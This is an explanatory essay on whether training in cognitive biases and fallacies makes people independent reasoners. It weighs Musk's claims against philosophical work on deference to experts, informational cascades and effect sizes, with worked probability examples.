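# Reasoning from first principles, by analogy and from authority: what training in cognitive biases and fallacies can and cannot achieve

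## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Reasoning from first principles means starting from statements one takes as basic and working from them to a conclusion. It is usually contrasted with reasoning by analogy, which relies on a similar case, and reasoning from authority, which relies on what an expert says. A popular claim links first-principles reasoning to training in cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies to misjudge, and informal fallacies, which are types of argument that persuade more than they should. According to this claim, people who learn about them can reason independently, and people who never do will only repeat what authorities say.

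The claim in its current form owes much to two statements by Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind Tesla and SpaceX, though neither contains the whole claim. Musk made the earlier one in *The mind behind Tesla, SpaceX, SolarCity* (2013), a conversation with Chris Anderson at the TED conference. He advised people to "boil things down to their fundamental truths and reason up from there" instead of reasoning by analogy (transcribed in Farnam Street's *Elon Musk*).

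*Entrepreneur Elon Musk Talks About his Background in Physics*, by the science writer Alaina Levine, records an example Musk gave her. He said the price of rockets had stayed flat for decades, and in the United States it had risen. Someone reasoning by analogy would conclude that rockets simply cost that much. Musk instead asked what a rocket is made of and what those materials cost, found that they came to a few percent of the price, and inferred that a much cheaper rocket must be possible. He has made a similar calculation for batteries. In the interview with Levine, he conceded that nobody can run everyday life this way, because it takes too much mental effort, and that he saves it for the problems that matter most.

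Other writers make stronger claims for the method. Wait But Why's *The Cook and the Chef*, a long blog essay on Musk, extends it to choosing one's goals in life and says anyone can use it. Clear, in *First Principles*, suggests it may be the "single best approach to learn how to think for yourself".

Musk made his other statement on Twitter on 19 December 2021, when he posted a chart of 50 cognitive biases with the words "Should be taught to all at a young age", according to Republic World's *Elon Musk shares list of 50 Cognitive biases* (2021). TitleMax, a loan company, made the chart, according to The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk* (2022). The post drew over 325,000 likes, according to *Know of any randomised trials teaching debiasing in schools*, in which researchers asked for studies to find out whether Musk was right. Their answer, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches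 to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), pools 54 trials. Number 35 on the chart is authority bias, which *50 Cognitive Biases*, a paraphrase of all the entries, defines as "Putting too much stock in authority figures". This entry connects Musk's two statements through the idea that people who learn the list will stop taking other people's word for things.

The claim is that learning the biases and fallacies is enough to make someone an independent reasoner, and that nobody becomes one without it. Taken literally, the second part is false, because people worked things out for themselves before 1974, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the article that set off most modern research on biases. A fairer reading is that the training helps people judge for themselves, and helps enough to be worth teaching to everybody. That reading can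 be tested, but the terms need to be clarified first.

### First principles, analogy and authority

Suppose someone wants to know whether a sofa will go through the front door.

A *first principle* is a statement that a reasoner takes as basic in an argument and derives other statements from. Here, a reasoner could start from the principle that a wooden frame does not shrink and derive the answer using the measurements of the frame and the doorway. In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle defined a basic truth as a proposition with no other proposition prior to it, and he argued that there must be some. A chain of proofs either goes on forever, goes round in a circle, or stops. An endless chain proves nothing, and a circle would put the same premise both before and after itself, so the chain must stop at premises that people know without proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's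 Logic* explains, he thought that the mind has a natural capacity to recognise such premises, but only after repeated experience.

In his *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason* (1637), René Descartes resolved to discard the opinions he had taken on trust and to reject anything he could find the least reason to doubt. "I think, therefore I am" survived this test, and he accepted it as the first principle of his philosophy. Musk's fundamental truths don't have to meet so strict a standard. His argument starts from the price of a metal, which can be doubted and can be explained further. Most people who now recommend first principles seem to use the term in this looser sense.

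*Reasoning by analogy* means drawing a conclusion about a new case from its similarity to a known one. For example, if the neighbours got a similar sofa through an identical front door, this one will probably fit. Musk uses the term more narrowly, to mean "copying other people with minor variations". Copying is only one use of analogy. A doctor who recognises a rash because an earlier patient had a similar one also reasons by analogy, without copying anyone. Much of the disagreement over analogy arises because people switch between the two senses.

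An *authority* is a person or body whose word people take as a reason to believe something, such as the furniture shop's delivery fitter. Lander University's *Ad Verecundiam (Argument from Authority) Explained with Examples* adds that a person or body is an authority only in a specific field. The fitter is an authority on whether a sofa will fit through a doorway, but not on mortgages. *Deference* is adopting someone's conclusion because they hold it, without weighing their reasons. The buyer who orders the sofa because the fitter said it would fit is deferring to the fitter.

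*Independent judgement* is reaching a conclusion by weighing the reasons oneself, whoever supplied them. A buyer who asks the fitter for the sofa's dimensions and then measures the door has judged independently whether it will fit. So people can consult an authority without deferring to it. The popular claim tends to blur this by implying that people must either discover everything afresh or parrot others. Descartes did not recommend his own project to everyone. He wrote that people modest enough to see that others judge better than they do should follow those others, and that he would have done so himself if he had had only one teacher or had never learned how widely the learned disagree.

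### Biases and fallacies

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic tendency to judge in a way that departs from a stated standard of good reasoning. "Systematic" means that the errors lean one way instead of scattering. A common example, given in the version of Tversky and Kahneman's article that opens Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's *Judgment under Uncertainty*, is judging distance by eye. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, so they tend to overestimate it in poor visibility, when outlines blur, and underestimate it on a clear day. The standard here is the measured distance. For many biases the standard is probability theory or logic, and in those cases people can argue about whether it suits the task.

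The rule of thumb behind a bias may still be useful. The abstract of Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes such shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective", though they lead to predictable errors. Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, add that biases are largely unconscious and feel natural, which suggests why learning a list of their names might not do much to reduce them.

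An *informal fallacy* is a type of argument said to persuade more than it should because of its content or use, not its logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* offers as a working definition of any fallacy "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". One example is an advertisement in which a footballer recommends a vitamin pill. The same words from a pharmacist could make a respectable argument, so one can find the fault only by asking who is speaking and about what. A bad analogy is also an informal fallacy. The encyclopedia's example argues that because children want to play with new toys, nations will want to use new weapons. There is nothing wrong with arguing from likeness, but children with toys are too little like nations with weapons to support this conclusion.

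A bias is a tendency in a person, whereas a fallacy is a fault in an argument. Westphal (2017), a philosopher answering a student's question, makes much the same distinction. Either can occur without the other. The driver who misjudges a distance in fog has a bias but has made no argument. The copywriter who hired the footballer has made a fallacious argument, but may correctly judge that the footballer understands nothing about vitamins.

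Biases and fallacies do often occur together. Correia (2011), in *Biases and fallacies*, proposes that the "focusing illusion", attending to only part of the available evidence, is a main source of hasty generalisation, where someone draws a broad conclusion from too few cases. How far this connection helps a teacher is disputed. The philosopher Paul Thagard, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that much bad reasoning comes from unconscious goals and emotions, so naming the fallacy in someone's stated argument leaves the cause untouched. The encyclopedia replies that a mistake is distinct from its cause, and that one still needs an account of what went wrong. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that finding faults in arguments and reducing one's own biases are separate skills, which researchers have to test separately.

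Popular lists mix up biases and fallacies. Musk's chart includes the sunk cost fallacy (spending more on a failing project because of what one has already spent) and the gambler's fallacy (expecting past coin tosses to influence the next one). Despite their names, both are biases because they are tendencies in people. The chart also includes the placebo effect, which it describes as not strictly a bias. In *50 Cognitive Biases*, the phrase "too much stock" in the definition of authority bias implies that some amount is right, but the one-line definition doesn't explain how to find that amount. Another entry on the chart, reactance, is roughly the opposite error of doing the reverse of what one is told because one feels pushed.

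### Knowing the name, being less biased, judging for oneself

The popular claim treats three achievements as one, although a person can have one without another. Take the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. A manager who can define it correctly may be no less prone to it, and still rate the best-looking applicant as the most competent. Her colleague has never heard the term, but he marks written work with the names and photographs removed, and this procedure makes his marking less biased.

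Being less biased also differs from judging independently. A patient who recognizes how little she knows about kidneys and does what her specialist tells her may show no bias, but she is relying on the specialist's judgment. A man who spends a year reading about the moon landings and concludes that NASA faked them has weighed the reasons himself, but he has done it badly.

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, written by members of the team that reviewed the trials, says that students can understand confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and still go looking for such information. It compares this to an optical illusion that still fools people who know it is one. What a study measured therefore matters a great deal. A quiz on definitions tests knowledge of names, while a task on which people typically err in one direction tests for bias.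 Neither shows whether someone has begun to weigh reasons instead of adopting conclusions. A result for knowledge, bias or reasoning is weak evidence about the other two until the link between them has been tested.

### How to read an effect size

Whether training works is a question about averages, and the evidence comes mostly as numbers of one particular kind.

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the training by chance. The people who get no training, or something unrelated, form the *control group*. With enough people in each group, the two will be roughly alike in everything else, so a clear difference in their scores afterwards is good evidence that the training caused it. If students chose for themselves whether to take a course on biases, comparing those who took it with those who did not would be misleading, because the keen ones might have done better anyway.

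An *effect size* expresses that difference in a unit that works for any test. The common one is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of trained group − average of control group) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Poldrack (2020), a statistics textbook, gives the formula for pooling it from both groups: *s* = √[((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)], where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. A related measure, *g*, reduces *d* to correct for small samples, by about 4% in a study of 20 people and by almost nothing in a large one.

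Suppose the control group averages 50 points on a test of resistance to bias, the standard deviation is 10, and the trained group averages 52.6. Then *d* is 2.6 ÷ 10, or 0.26. If scores follow the usual bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the share of trained people who score above the untrained average is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *d* (Ventura-León, 2018). For a *d* of 0.26, that is about 60%. Without training it would be 50%, since half of the untrained people score above their own average. So for every hundred people trained, about ten more score above the untrained average than would have without training.

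Ventura-León's other formulas convert the same number into the chance that a randomly chosen trained person outscores a randomly chosen untrained one, and into the amount of overlap between the two bell curves.

| Effect size (*d*) | Trained people above the untrained average | Chance that a trained person outscores an untrained one | Overlap of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
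| 0.10 | 54% | 53% | 96% |
| 0.26 | 60% | 57% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 64% | 80% |
| 1.00 | 84% | 76% | 62% |

Groups overlap even when an effect is large. In Poldrack's example, the height difference between men and women is very large by the conventional scale, yet many women are taller than many men.

A single trial gives only an estimate, so researchers report a *confidence interval* around it. A 95% interval comes from a method that would produce an interval containing the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Pfänder and Altay (2025) report in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* that people are better at rating false news as false than true news as true, with an effect of 0.32 and an interval from 0.24 to 0.39. The whole interval lies above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation. If it had run from −0.05 to 0.69, the data would have been compatible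 with no difference.

An effect whose interval excludes zero can still be too small to matter. Collins, in *Effect sizes*, asks which is more interesting, a statistically significant treatment that could make every Australian $2 better off or one that just misses significance and could make them $1,000 better off. An average effect of 0.26 could mean that everybody improved a little or that a few people improved a lot. Its meaning also depends on the test, because an effect of 0.26 on a quiz at the end of a lesson is a very different finding from one of 0.26 on real decisions a year later.

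### Three views

The dispute over the popular claim is about how a novice, someone without expert knowledge of the question at hand, should decide what to believe. Defenders of bias and fallacy training hold that it enables novices to weigh the reasons for themselves, and that without it they have to rely on whoever sounds authoritative. Defenders of expertise hold that novices usually can't weigh the reasons well enough to do better than the people who know the subject, and so should usually defer to them. Others hold that good judgement comes from knowing a particular subject and its past cases, and that no general training in reasoning can replace that knowledge.

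## The case for training people to judge for themselves

The idea that people should judge for themselves, and need training to do it, is much older than research on cognitive bias. The English philosopher John Locke stated it in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), in a passage that Battersby quotes in *Assessing Expert Claims*. Locke wrote that we may as well hope to see with other people's eyes as to know by their understandings. Other people's opinions "floating" in our brains, he said, leave us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. He compared them to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to spend it.

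People who have worked out why a conclusion is true can also work out whether it still holds when conditions change. Someone who knows why a bridge stands can work out whether it will stand in a flood, but someone who has only heard that it is safe has no basis for judging.

Locke turned to the training itself in *Of the Conduct of the Understanding* (1706), which he began in 1697 as a chapter of the *Essay* and never finished. He described three ways in which people fail to use their reason. Some hardly reason at all and follow parents, neighbours or ministers to save themselves the trouble. Others let passion decide, and follow reason only as far as it suits their interest or party. A third group reasons sincerely but sees only part of the matter, a fault Locke thought everyone shared. Stoneham and Thorsson (2021), in *Locke on Cognitive Bias*, read the work as a forerunner of Tversky and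 Kahneman's research.

Most people, he added, don't notice that anything is missing. When their plans fail, they blame bad luck or somebody else. They also argue from bad principles, for instance that a doctrine must be true because the leaders of their party are good men. When questioned, they may admit that the principle is unreliable, and then use it again at the next chance.

In his essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant called people immature if they could not use their understanding without someone else's guidance, and he blamed them for it when they lacked courage rather than intelligence. He observed that it is comfortable to let a book think for us, a pastor act as our conscience and a doctor choose our diet. His motto was "Dare to know!", but he thought few people would manage this alone and put more hope in free public argument.

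Locke and Kant would therefore want different things from a course. Lessons may help people who defer because they have never practised reasoning, but people who defer because they are afraid of disagreement could learn the name of every bias and still do what the pastor tells them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Locke's project in the Sequences, the foundational essays of the online forum LessWrong. The main theme of *Sequence Highlights*, a selection of fifty of them, is that people can think about their own thinking, and so can notice where their ordinary reasoning fails and improve it. *Sequence Highlights* also argues that there are laws that determine, at least in theory, what to believe given the evidence, and that even the scientific method is too crude to keep a researcher from wasting years on a hopeless project.

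If both are right, the same standard applies to everyone and stands above any authority. Those who know the standard, and know where people usually fall short of it, have some means of checking what a professor tells them other than asking another professor.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers links bias to authority exactly as the popular claim does, though Locke comes close. The argument below is a reconstruction.

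1. People either work a belief out for themselves or take it over from someone else.
2. Untrained people make systematic errors in reasoning that they cannot see.
3. So untrained people either go wrong when they work things out or fall back on others.
4. People who know the biases and fallacies can find and correct these errors.
5. Therefore only trained people judge independently.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all the premises are true. Step 3 allows for untrained people who work things out and get them wrong, like the man convinced that NASA faked the moon landings. These people still judge independently, so the argument could establish at most that only trained people judge independently *and well*.

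Even that needs an extra premise, because step 4 is that the training is enough to correct the errors, while the word "only" in step 5 means that nothing else would. Locke himself recommended two other remedies. He wanted everyone who had the time to learn mathematics, "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures". He also advised people to talk things over with others, including those less able than themselves, because everybody sees a question from a slightly different position.

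Premise 1 leaves out mixed cases, which make up a great deal of what people believe. Battersby's best example is a court of law. When two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed, the court makes both explain their reasoning, then weighs their methods, their clarity and any sign of partiality. It neither redoes the engineering nor simply takes one engineer's word. Battersby thinks any rational person should treat experts this way, though he concedes that a layperson still trusts the expert not to have left out contrary evidence.

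Premise 4 is a factual claim that trials can test, but it is already in tension with premise 2, because a list may do little against errors that people cannot see. Locke wrote that everyone complains of the prejudices that mislead other people, "as if he were free and had none of his own". Such a person could use a chart of 50 biases to make new accusations against others, a danger that Yudkowsky has also warned of.

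Locke also doubted that anyone learns to reason from rules. "Nobody is made anything by hearing of rules", he wrote, and he thought a lecture would no more produce a strict reasoner than a painter. He thought reasoning takes long practice, preferably from childhood. He agrees with Musk about starting young, but a chart is the sort of teaching he thought useless. Kant was harsher and called mechanically applied rules and formulas the shackles of a permanent immaturity.

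It is also odd to learn independent judgement from a list. The Cognitive Bias Codex, a popular chart that researchers often use, sorts biases into four families. Stoneham and Thorsson point out that it doesn't represent a scientific consensus and has no basis in peer-reviewed research. The chart that Musk posted came from a loan company. Most people who can recite either chart have taken it on trust, so by the standard of premise 1 they are just relying on one more authority.

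This doesn't defeat the case for training. A teacher can let pupils make an error before naming it, which gives them some evidence of their own that the bias exists. Without such evidence, Locke's complaint about schoolteachers applies. He thought that teachers who instil principles, even good ones, only get their pupils to accept the teacher's opinions on faith.

Another objection to critical thinking is that it is less reliable than asking experts, which is why the philosopher Michael Huemer calls it irresponsible.

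A more modest argument is that if training reduces the errors people can't see for themselves, they can judge well on more questions and have less need to defer. This argument is valid, but its value depends on how much training reduces errors and on which questions. It also assumes that judging for oneself is worth the trouble when somebody more reliable is available, which is far from obvious.

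### Why a group needs people who do not copy

The best argument that training people to judge for themselves is worth the effort comes from economics and concerns the good of the group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, proved that sensible people who decide one after another can copy each other into a mistake, even though they have enough information between them to avoid it. An *informational cascade* occurs when a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, is to follow them regardless of her own information.

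Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment that initially has an even chance of working. Each doctor has a private signal, perhaps an impression from a few patients, that is right two times in three. Each can see what earlier doctors decided but not what they observed. A doctor who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her decision. If his own signal agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. The table gives the possibilities when the treatment works and adopting it is therefore the right choice.

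| Ann's signal | Bob's signal | Probability | Both adopt | They differ | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 2/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| wrong | wrong | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Total | | 1 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Suppose Carol decides third, after Ann and Bob have both adopted the treatment. Ann and Bob both adopt with probability 5/9 if the treatment works and 2/9 if it doesn't, so the odds are 5 to 2 that it works. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, which is twice as likely when the treatment fails, the odds fall to 5 to 4. They still favour the treatment, so Carol adopts it against her own evidence.

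Dan, who is fourth, learns nothing from Carol's decision, because she would have adopted either way, so he faces the same 5 to 2 odds she did. The same is true of every doctor after him. The hundredth sees 99 adoptions but has no more evidence than Carol had.

If Ann and Bob differ, their signals cancel and Carol starts afresh, as Ann did. So a wrong herd can begin with the first pair (probability 2/9), with the second pair if the first pair differed (2/9 × 2/9), and so on. The sum is 2/7, or about 29%. For signals that are right with probability *p*, the general formula for ending in the right herd is:

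*P*(right herd) = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

With *p* = 2/3, this gives 5/7, or about 71%. Herds also form fast, with about a 1 in 1,800 chance that none has started after ten doctors.

A doctor who ignored her colleagues would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying helps each doctor a little, and each is right to do it. But it makes the group much less accurate. If 101 doctors each voted on their own signal alone, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Even a majority of three would be right 74% of the time, which is more often than an endless line of doctors copying one another.

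An eminent colleague can make a profession's collective judgment worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, describes a case in which everyone knows that one doctor, Ann, has a slightly better signal than the rest. Bob now follows her even when his own signal conflicts with hers, and so does everyone after him. The whole profession then relies on Ann's impressions and is right only slightly more than 67% of the time. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders.

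Real cases are messier than the model, but some closely resemble it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. They also cite field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information.

This is a strong argument for having independent judges but a much weaker one for bias training, because the doctors in the model have no biases. They herd because they weigh the evidence perfectly. A biased doctor can even help. Suppose Bob slightly overrates his own signal, and everyone except Bob knows it. He follows it when he would otherwise have tossed a coin, so later doctors can infer his evidence from his decision. If signals are right two times in three, his overconfidence cuts the chance of a wrong herd from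 about 29% to 24%.

Sharing the evidence would help far more. If each doctor could see what all the earlier ones had observed, the doctors would almost certainly settle on the right answer eventually, and later ones could safely go along with it.

Bias training might still help the 101 voters. Their majority is so reliable because their errors are independent and mostly cancel out. A shared bias pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, and counting votes doesn't remove it. If training weakened that bias, the majority would be more reliable.

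It is also unclear how many people need to judge independently. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that the duty to do so falls on experts. About 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity contributes to global warming. If nearly all of them had simply accepted the word of a small and powerful group, their agreement would be no better evidence than that group's opinion. It is strong evidence because thousands of them have assessed the matter for themselves. But a reliable consensus is only useful if other people rely on it, so Dellsén thinks laypeople should defer to the experts.

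### What a novice gains by thinking

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, gives novices a separate reason to judge for themselves. He grants that on almost any question somebody else is more likely to be right. In one of his examples, Luna has heard the molecular formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. She could try to derive it herself from measurements, but she would probably bungle them and end up further from the truth. Likewise, an amateur baker who wants a perfect dessert should let the television cook Martha Stewart make it if she is available.

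According to Matheson, one can't get understanding from an expert in this way. He describes a logic student, Dana, whose professor has taught her one of De Morgan's laws, such as the rule that "not both A and B" means the same as "either not A or not B". Dana believes the professor and, since the professor is reliable, knows that the rule is correct. One night, she thinks it through again and sees why it is correct. Her professor could only help her reach that understanding.

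Understanding the reasons for a belief also helps people judge whether new evidence counts against it. Another of Matheson's characters, Bill, believes on good testimony that butter is healthier than margarine. Then he hears that a certain set of nutrition studies was badly flawed. If he never learned what his source's belief rested on, he can't tell whether the news gives him a reason to change his mind.

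Matheson thinks that people can benefit from trying to judge for themselves even when they fail. In Matheson's example, Carl reads through the research on climate change but can't follow the statistics. He still believes the scientists, but he now knows what the debate is about and may have become humbler about his own abilities. Matheson admits that success can make people arrogant.

None of this is a reason to reject what experts say. Matheson objects to *mere* deference, where someone accepts an expert's answer and never works through the reasons. People can accept the answer first and work through the reasons afterwards. If they reach a different conclusion from the experts, he thinks they aren't justified in believing it. *Why Think for Yourself?*, a popular version of the argument in The Philosophers' Magazine, compares this to using a mathematics textbook with the answers in the back.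 Students learn by trying the problems, but when their answer differs from the book's, they should suspect their own working. The argument therefore gives little support to the hope that training will free people from authority.

Dellsén doubts that understanding requires independent judgement. If a teacher showed him how the rate at which a disease spreads depends on the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, he could grasp how these fit together without asking whether the teacher was right. That seems correct for epidemiology, where someone can see how a model works without checking it against the world. It is less convincing for Dana, because in logic, seeing why the rule holds includes seeing that it holds.

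Either way, the understanding comes from learning the subject. Dana needed to learn more logic and Carl more statistics, and neither would have learned it from a list of biases.

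## The case for relying on experts

Someone who learned enough statistics to follow the research on climate change would have to start again for nutrition, vaccines and bridges. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with this problem. He listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Some of it was probably beyond him. He had struggled with first-year calculus, so he doubted that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

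Hardwig thought it could be rational to believe something on an expert's word, because people can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. He didn't count this as evidence for the belief. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but denies that they do so without evidence. Worsnip's survey of the debate, *Deference to Experts*, explains that a reliable person's word is itself evidence for what they say. This seems right, and it helps Hardwig's case, because it means that people who trust a reliable doctor are following the evidence they have.

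Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 sightings of a rare kind of particle. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and about 50 more collecting data, and the group that analysed a third of the data spent another 60. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

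Hardwig concluded that people who tried to be independent about everything would end up with crude and unreliable beliefs. They can judge for themselves in a few chosen subjects. On everything else they can raise objections, but they have to let the experts decide whether those objections are any good, even if they still find them convincing. He made an exception for experts who are lying, have a stake in the outcome or are giving in to pressure from colleagues.

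So nobody can reason independently about most of what they believe, even with training. This argument does not rule out the modest hope that training will let people judge a few more questions well.

### Huemer's argument against thinking for oneself

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) went further and argued that ordinary people usually shouldn't try to work out the answer to a public controversy, even if they have time to study it.

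He imagines someone of ordinary ability who wants the truth about an issue such as gun control, on which many experts have published. She prefers a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one. Under the strategy he calls *Credulity*, she finds out what most experts think and believes that. Under *Skepticism*, she suspends judgement at once. Under *Critical Thinking*, she gathers the arguments and evidence from all sides, assesses them herself, and suspends judgement only if she can't form a clear impression. A critical thinker in this sense gives weight to an expert's reasons but none to the fact that an expert finds them convincing.

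Suppose someone has two instruments for telling whether an object has some property. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If she can use only one, she should use the better one, or neither if 80% isn't good enough. She should never choose the worse one, even if it is her own eyes.

Huemer then goes through what can happen if she chooses Critical Thinking. When the experts agree with one another, there are three possibilities:

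- She reaches their conclusion and has gained nothing over Credulity.
- She reaches a different conclusion and is probably wrong.
- She reaches no conclusion and has probably missed a truth she could have had for the asking.

Critical Thinking is never the best strategy, even when the experts are divided. A layperson who weighs the arguments herself may fail to reach a conclusion, in which case she could have suspended judgement at the start. If she does reach one, she has little reason to trust it, since people who know far more than she does couldn't settle the question.

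Textbooks tell students to make up their own minds. Huemer compares this to telling a friend with stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself.

Huemer also poses a puzzle for people who teach critical thinking. A student who has passed a course in it tells a busy professor that he has studied the nature of morality thoroughly and now accepts non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral statements express attitudes and not facts. Few professors would adopt this view on his word. But if the professor doesn't trust these methods in the student's hands, it is hard to see why the student should. One could answer that the course improved the student's reasoning without making it good enough to settle so difficult a question. But then the student shouldn't regard the question as settled either, which is Huemer's point.

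Huemer allows an exception for private decisions that no expert has discussed, which people have to think through for themselves. On public issues, he grants that Critical Thinking may be a layperson's best bet if something makes the experts less able than ordinary people to use its methods, or if the experts generally haven't tried to use them. Showing that experts are biased isn't enough, because ordinary people may be just as biased. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, expert bias alone gives an untrained novice no advantage, though a trained novice might have one if the training worked well enough to outweigh everything else the expert knows.

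### Combining an expert's opinion with one's own

Huemer's example allows the use of only one of the instruments. People can usually consult an expert and also think for themselves, so the effect of doing both is worth working out.

In a hypothetical case, an expert and a novice each answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the outset. The expert is right 80% of the time and the novice 60%. Their errors are independent, so the novice is equally likely to be wrong whether the expert is right or wrong.

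| Expert | Novice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| right | wrong | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |
| wrong | right | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |

The expert and the novice agree 56% of the time, and when they do, the expert is right in 48 cases out of 56, or about 86%. When they disagree, the expert is right in 32 cases out of 44, or about 73%. The novice should therefore be more confident when the expert agrees with her, but she should believe the expert either way. If she does, she will be right 80% of the time, the same as if she had deferred without thinking about the question.

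If the expert is right with probability *e* and the novice with probability *n*, the odds that the expert is right when they disagree are:

[*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)] × [(1 − *n*) ÷ *n*]

These odds favour the novice only if *n* is larger than *e*. A course that raised her accuracy from 60% to 70% would be a great success by most standards, but the expert would still be right in 63% of their disagreements. She could justifiably overrule the expert only if training raised her accuracy above 80%.

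Confidence can still affect what people do. Suppose a patient will have an operation only if she is at least 75% sure that she needs it. If her doctor recommends it and she takes his word for it, she is 80% sure and goes ahead. If she also thinks it through, she goes ahead when she agrees with him, but when she disagrees, her confidence falls below 75% and she gets a second opinion. Her own judgement is useful here, even though it is less reliable than her doctor's.

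Huemer considered this kind of mixture and rejected it for two reasons. The first was that a novice's opinion would count for very little next to those of many experts. This is true if the experts judge independently. When three experts of this quality agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, and a novice's dissent should lower that only to 97.7%. The second was that people give their own impressions too much weight, so the risk of thinking for themselves outweighs the small gain.

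If bias training taught people not to overrate their own opinions, it would remove one of Huemer's objections to combining those opinions with experts' opinions. But the people it helped would mostly overrule experts less often, which is nearly the opposite of the effect popularly claimed for such training.

These figures also depend on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the novice makes every mistake the expert makes and some of her own. If she disagrees with the expert, she is wrong. If she agrees, the expert is only 75% likely to be right, because their agreement rules out none of the expert's mistakes. Her opinion is therefore most useful when she has information or a way of thinking that the expert lacks.

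### Setting one's own reasons aside

Grundmann argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that novices should give their own reasons no weight once they have found an authority. He means someone the novice has good grounds to regard as an expert, as a better judge than she is, and as having very probably considered the relevant evidence she has. In his example, Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, says that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. Grundmann says you have no use for your own sum, because it makes no difference if it agrees with Bryan's and is probably mistaken if it doesn't.

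This is convincing for arithmetic, because Bryan has all the information you have. It is less convincing for a patient who forgot to mention a symptom. Her doctor hasn't considered all her evidence, so Grundmann's own condition seems not to hold. Agreement can also make a difference. With independent errors, it raised the novice's confidence from 80% to 86%, though it left her answer unchanged.

Grundmann also gives an argument that he credits to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If novices give their own reasons any weight, those reasons will sometimes lead them to disagree with the authority, and over many cases they will do worse than if they had simply deferred. In his example, an expert thinks a statement 55% likely to be true and a novice thinks it 10% likely. The novice trusts the expert twice as much as herself, so she averages the two figures with double weight on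 the expert's. The result is (2 × 55% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 40%, so she disbelieves a statement that the expert weakly believes.

Whether she has made a mistake depends on how reliable her confidence is. If one in ten of the statements she thinks 10% likely turn out to be true, her strong opinion is better evidence than the expert's weak one, and she is right to disbelieve. Grundmann doubts that novices' confidence is this reliable. He cites the psychologist David Dunning, who argues that incompetent people often feel sure of an answer because it comes easily or fits what they already believe.

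The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposes a compromise in which people follow experts unless what the experts say is highly doubtful or one is certain that they are wrong. Grundmann replies with the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in studies an average of 85% of people don't switch. Under Lackey's rule, they would reject the mathematicians' answer because it looks absurd to them. Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection has more force against a single expert than against a near-consensus, and that seems a sensible place to draw the line.

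Grundmann lets novices use reasons from outside the expert's subject, such as credentials, reputation and signs of bribery or bias. His example is Peter Duesberg, a well-known molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS. People could reject this without knowing any virology, because they could see that his colleagues had examined his arguments and hadn't accepted them. Grundmann also lets novices dispute a claim that rests on a fallacy.

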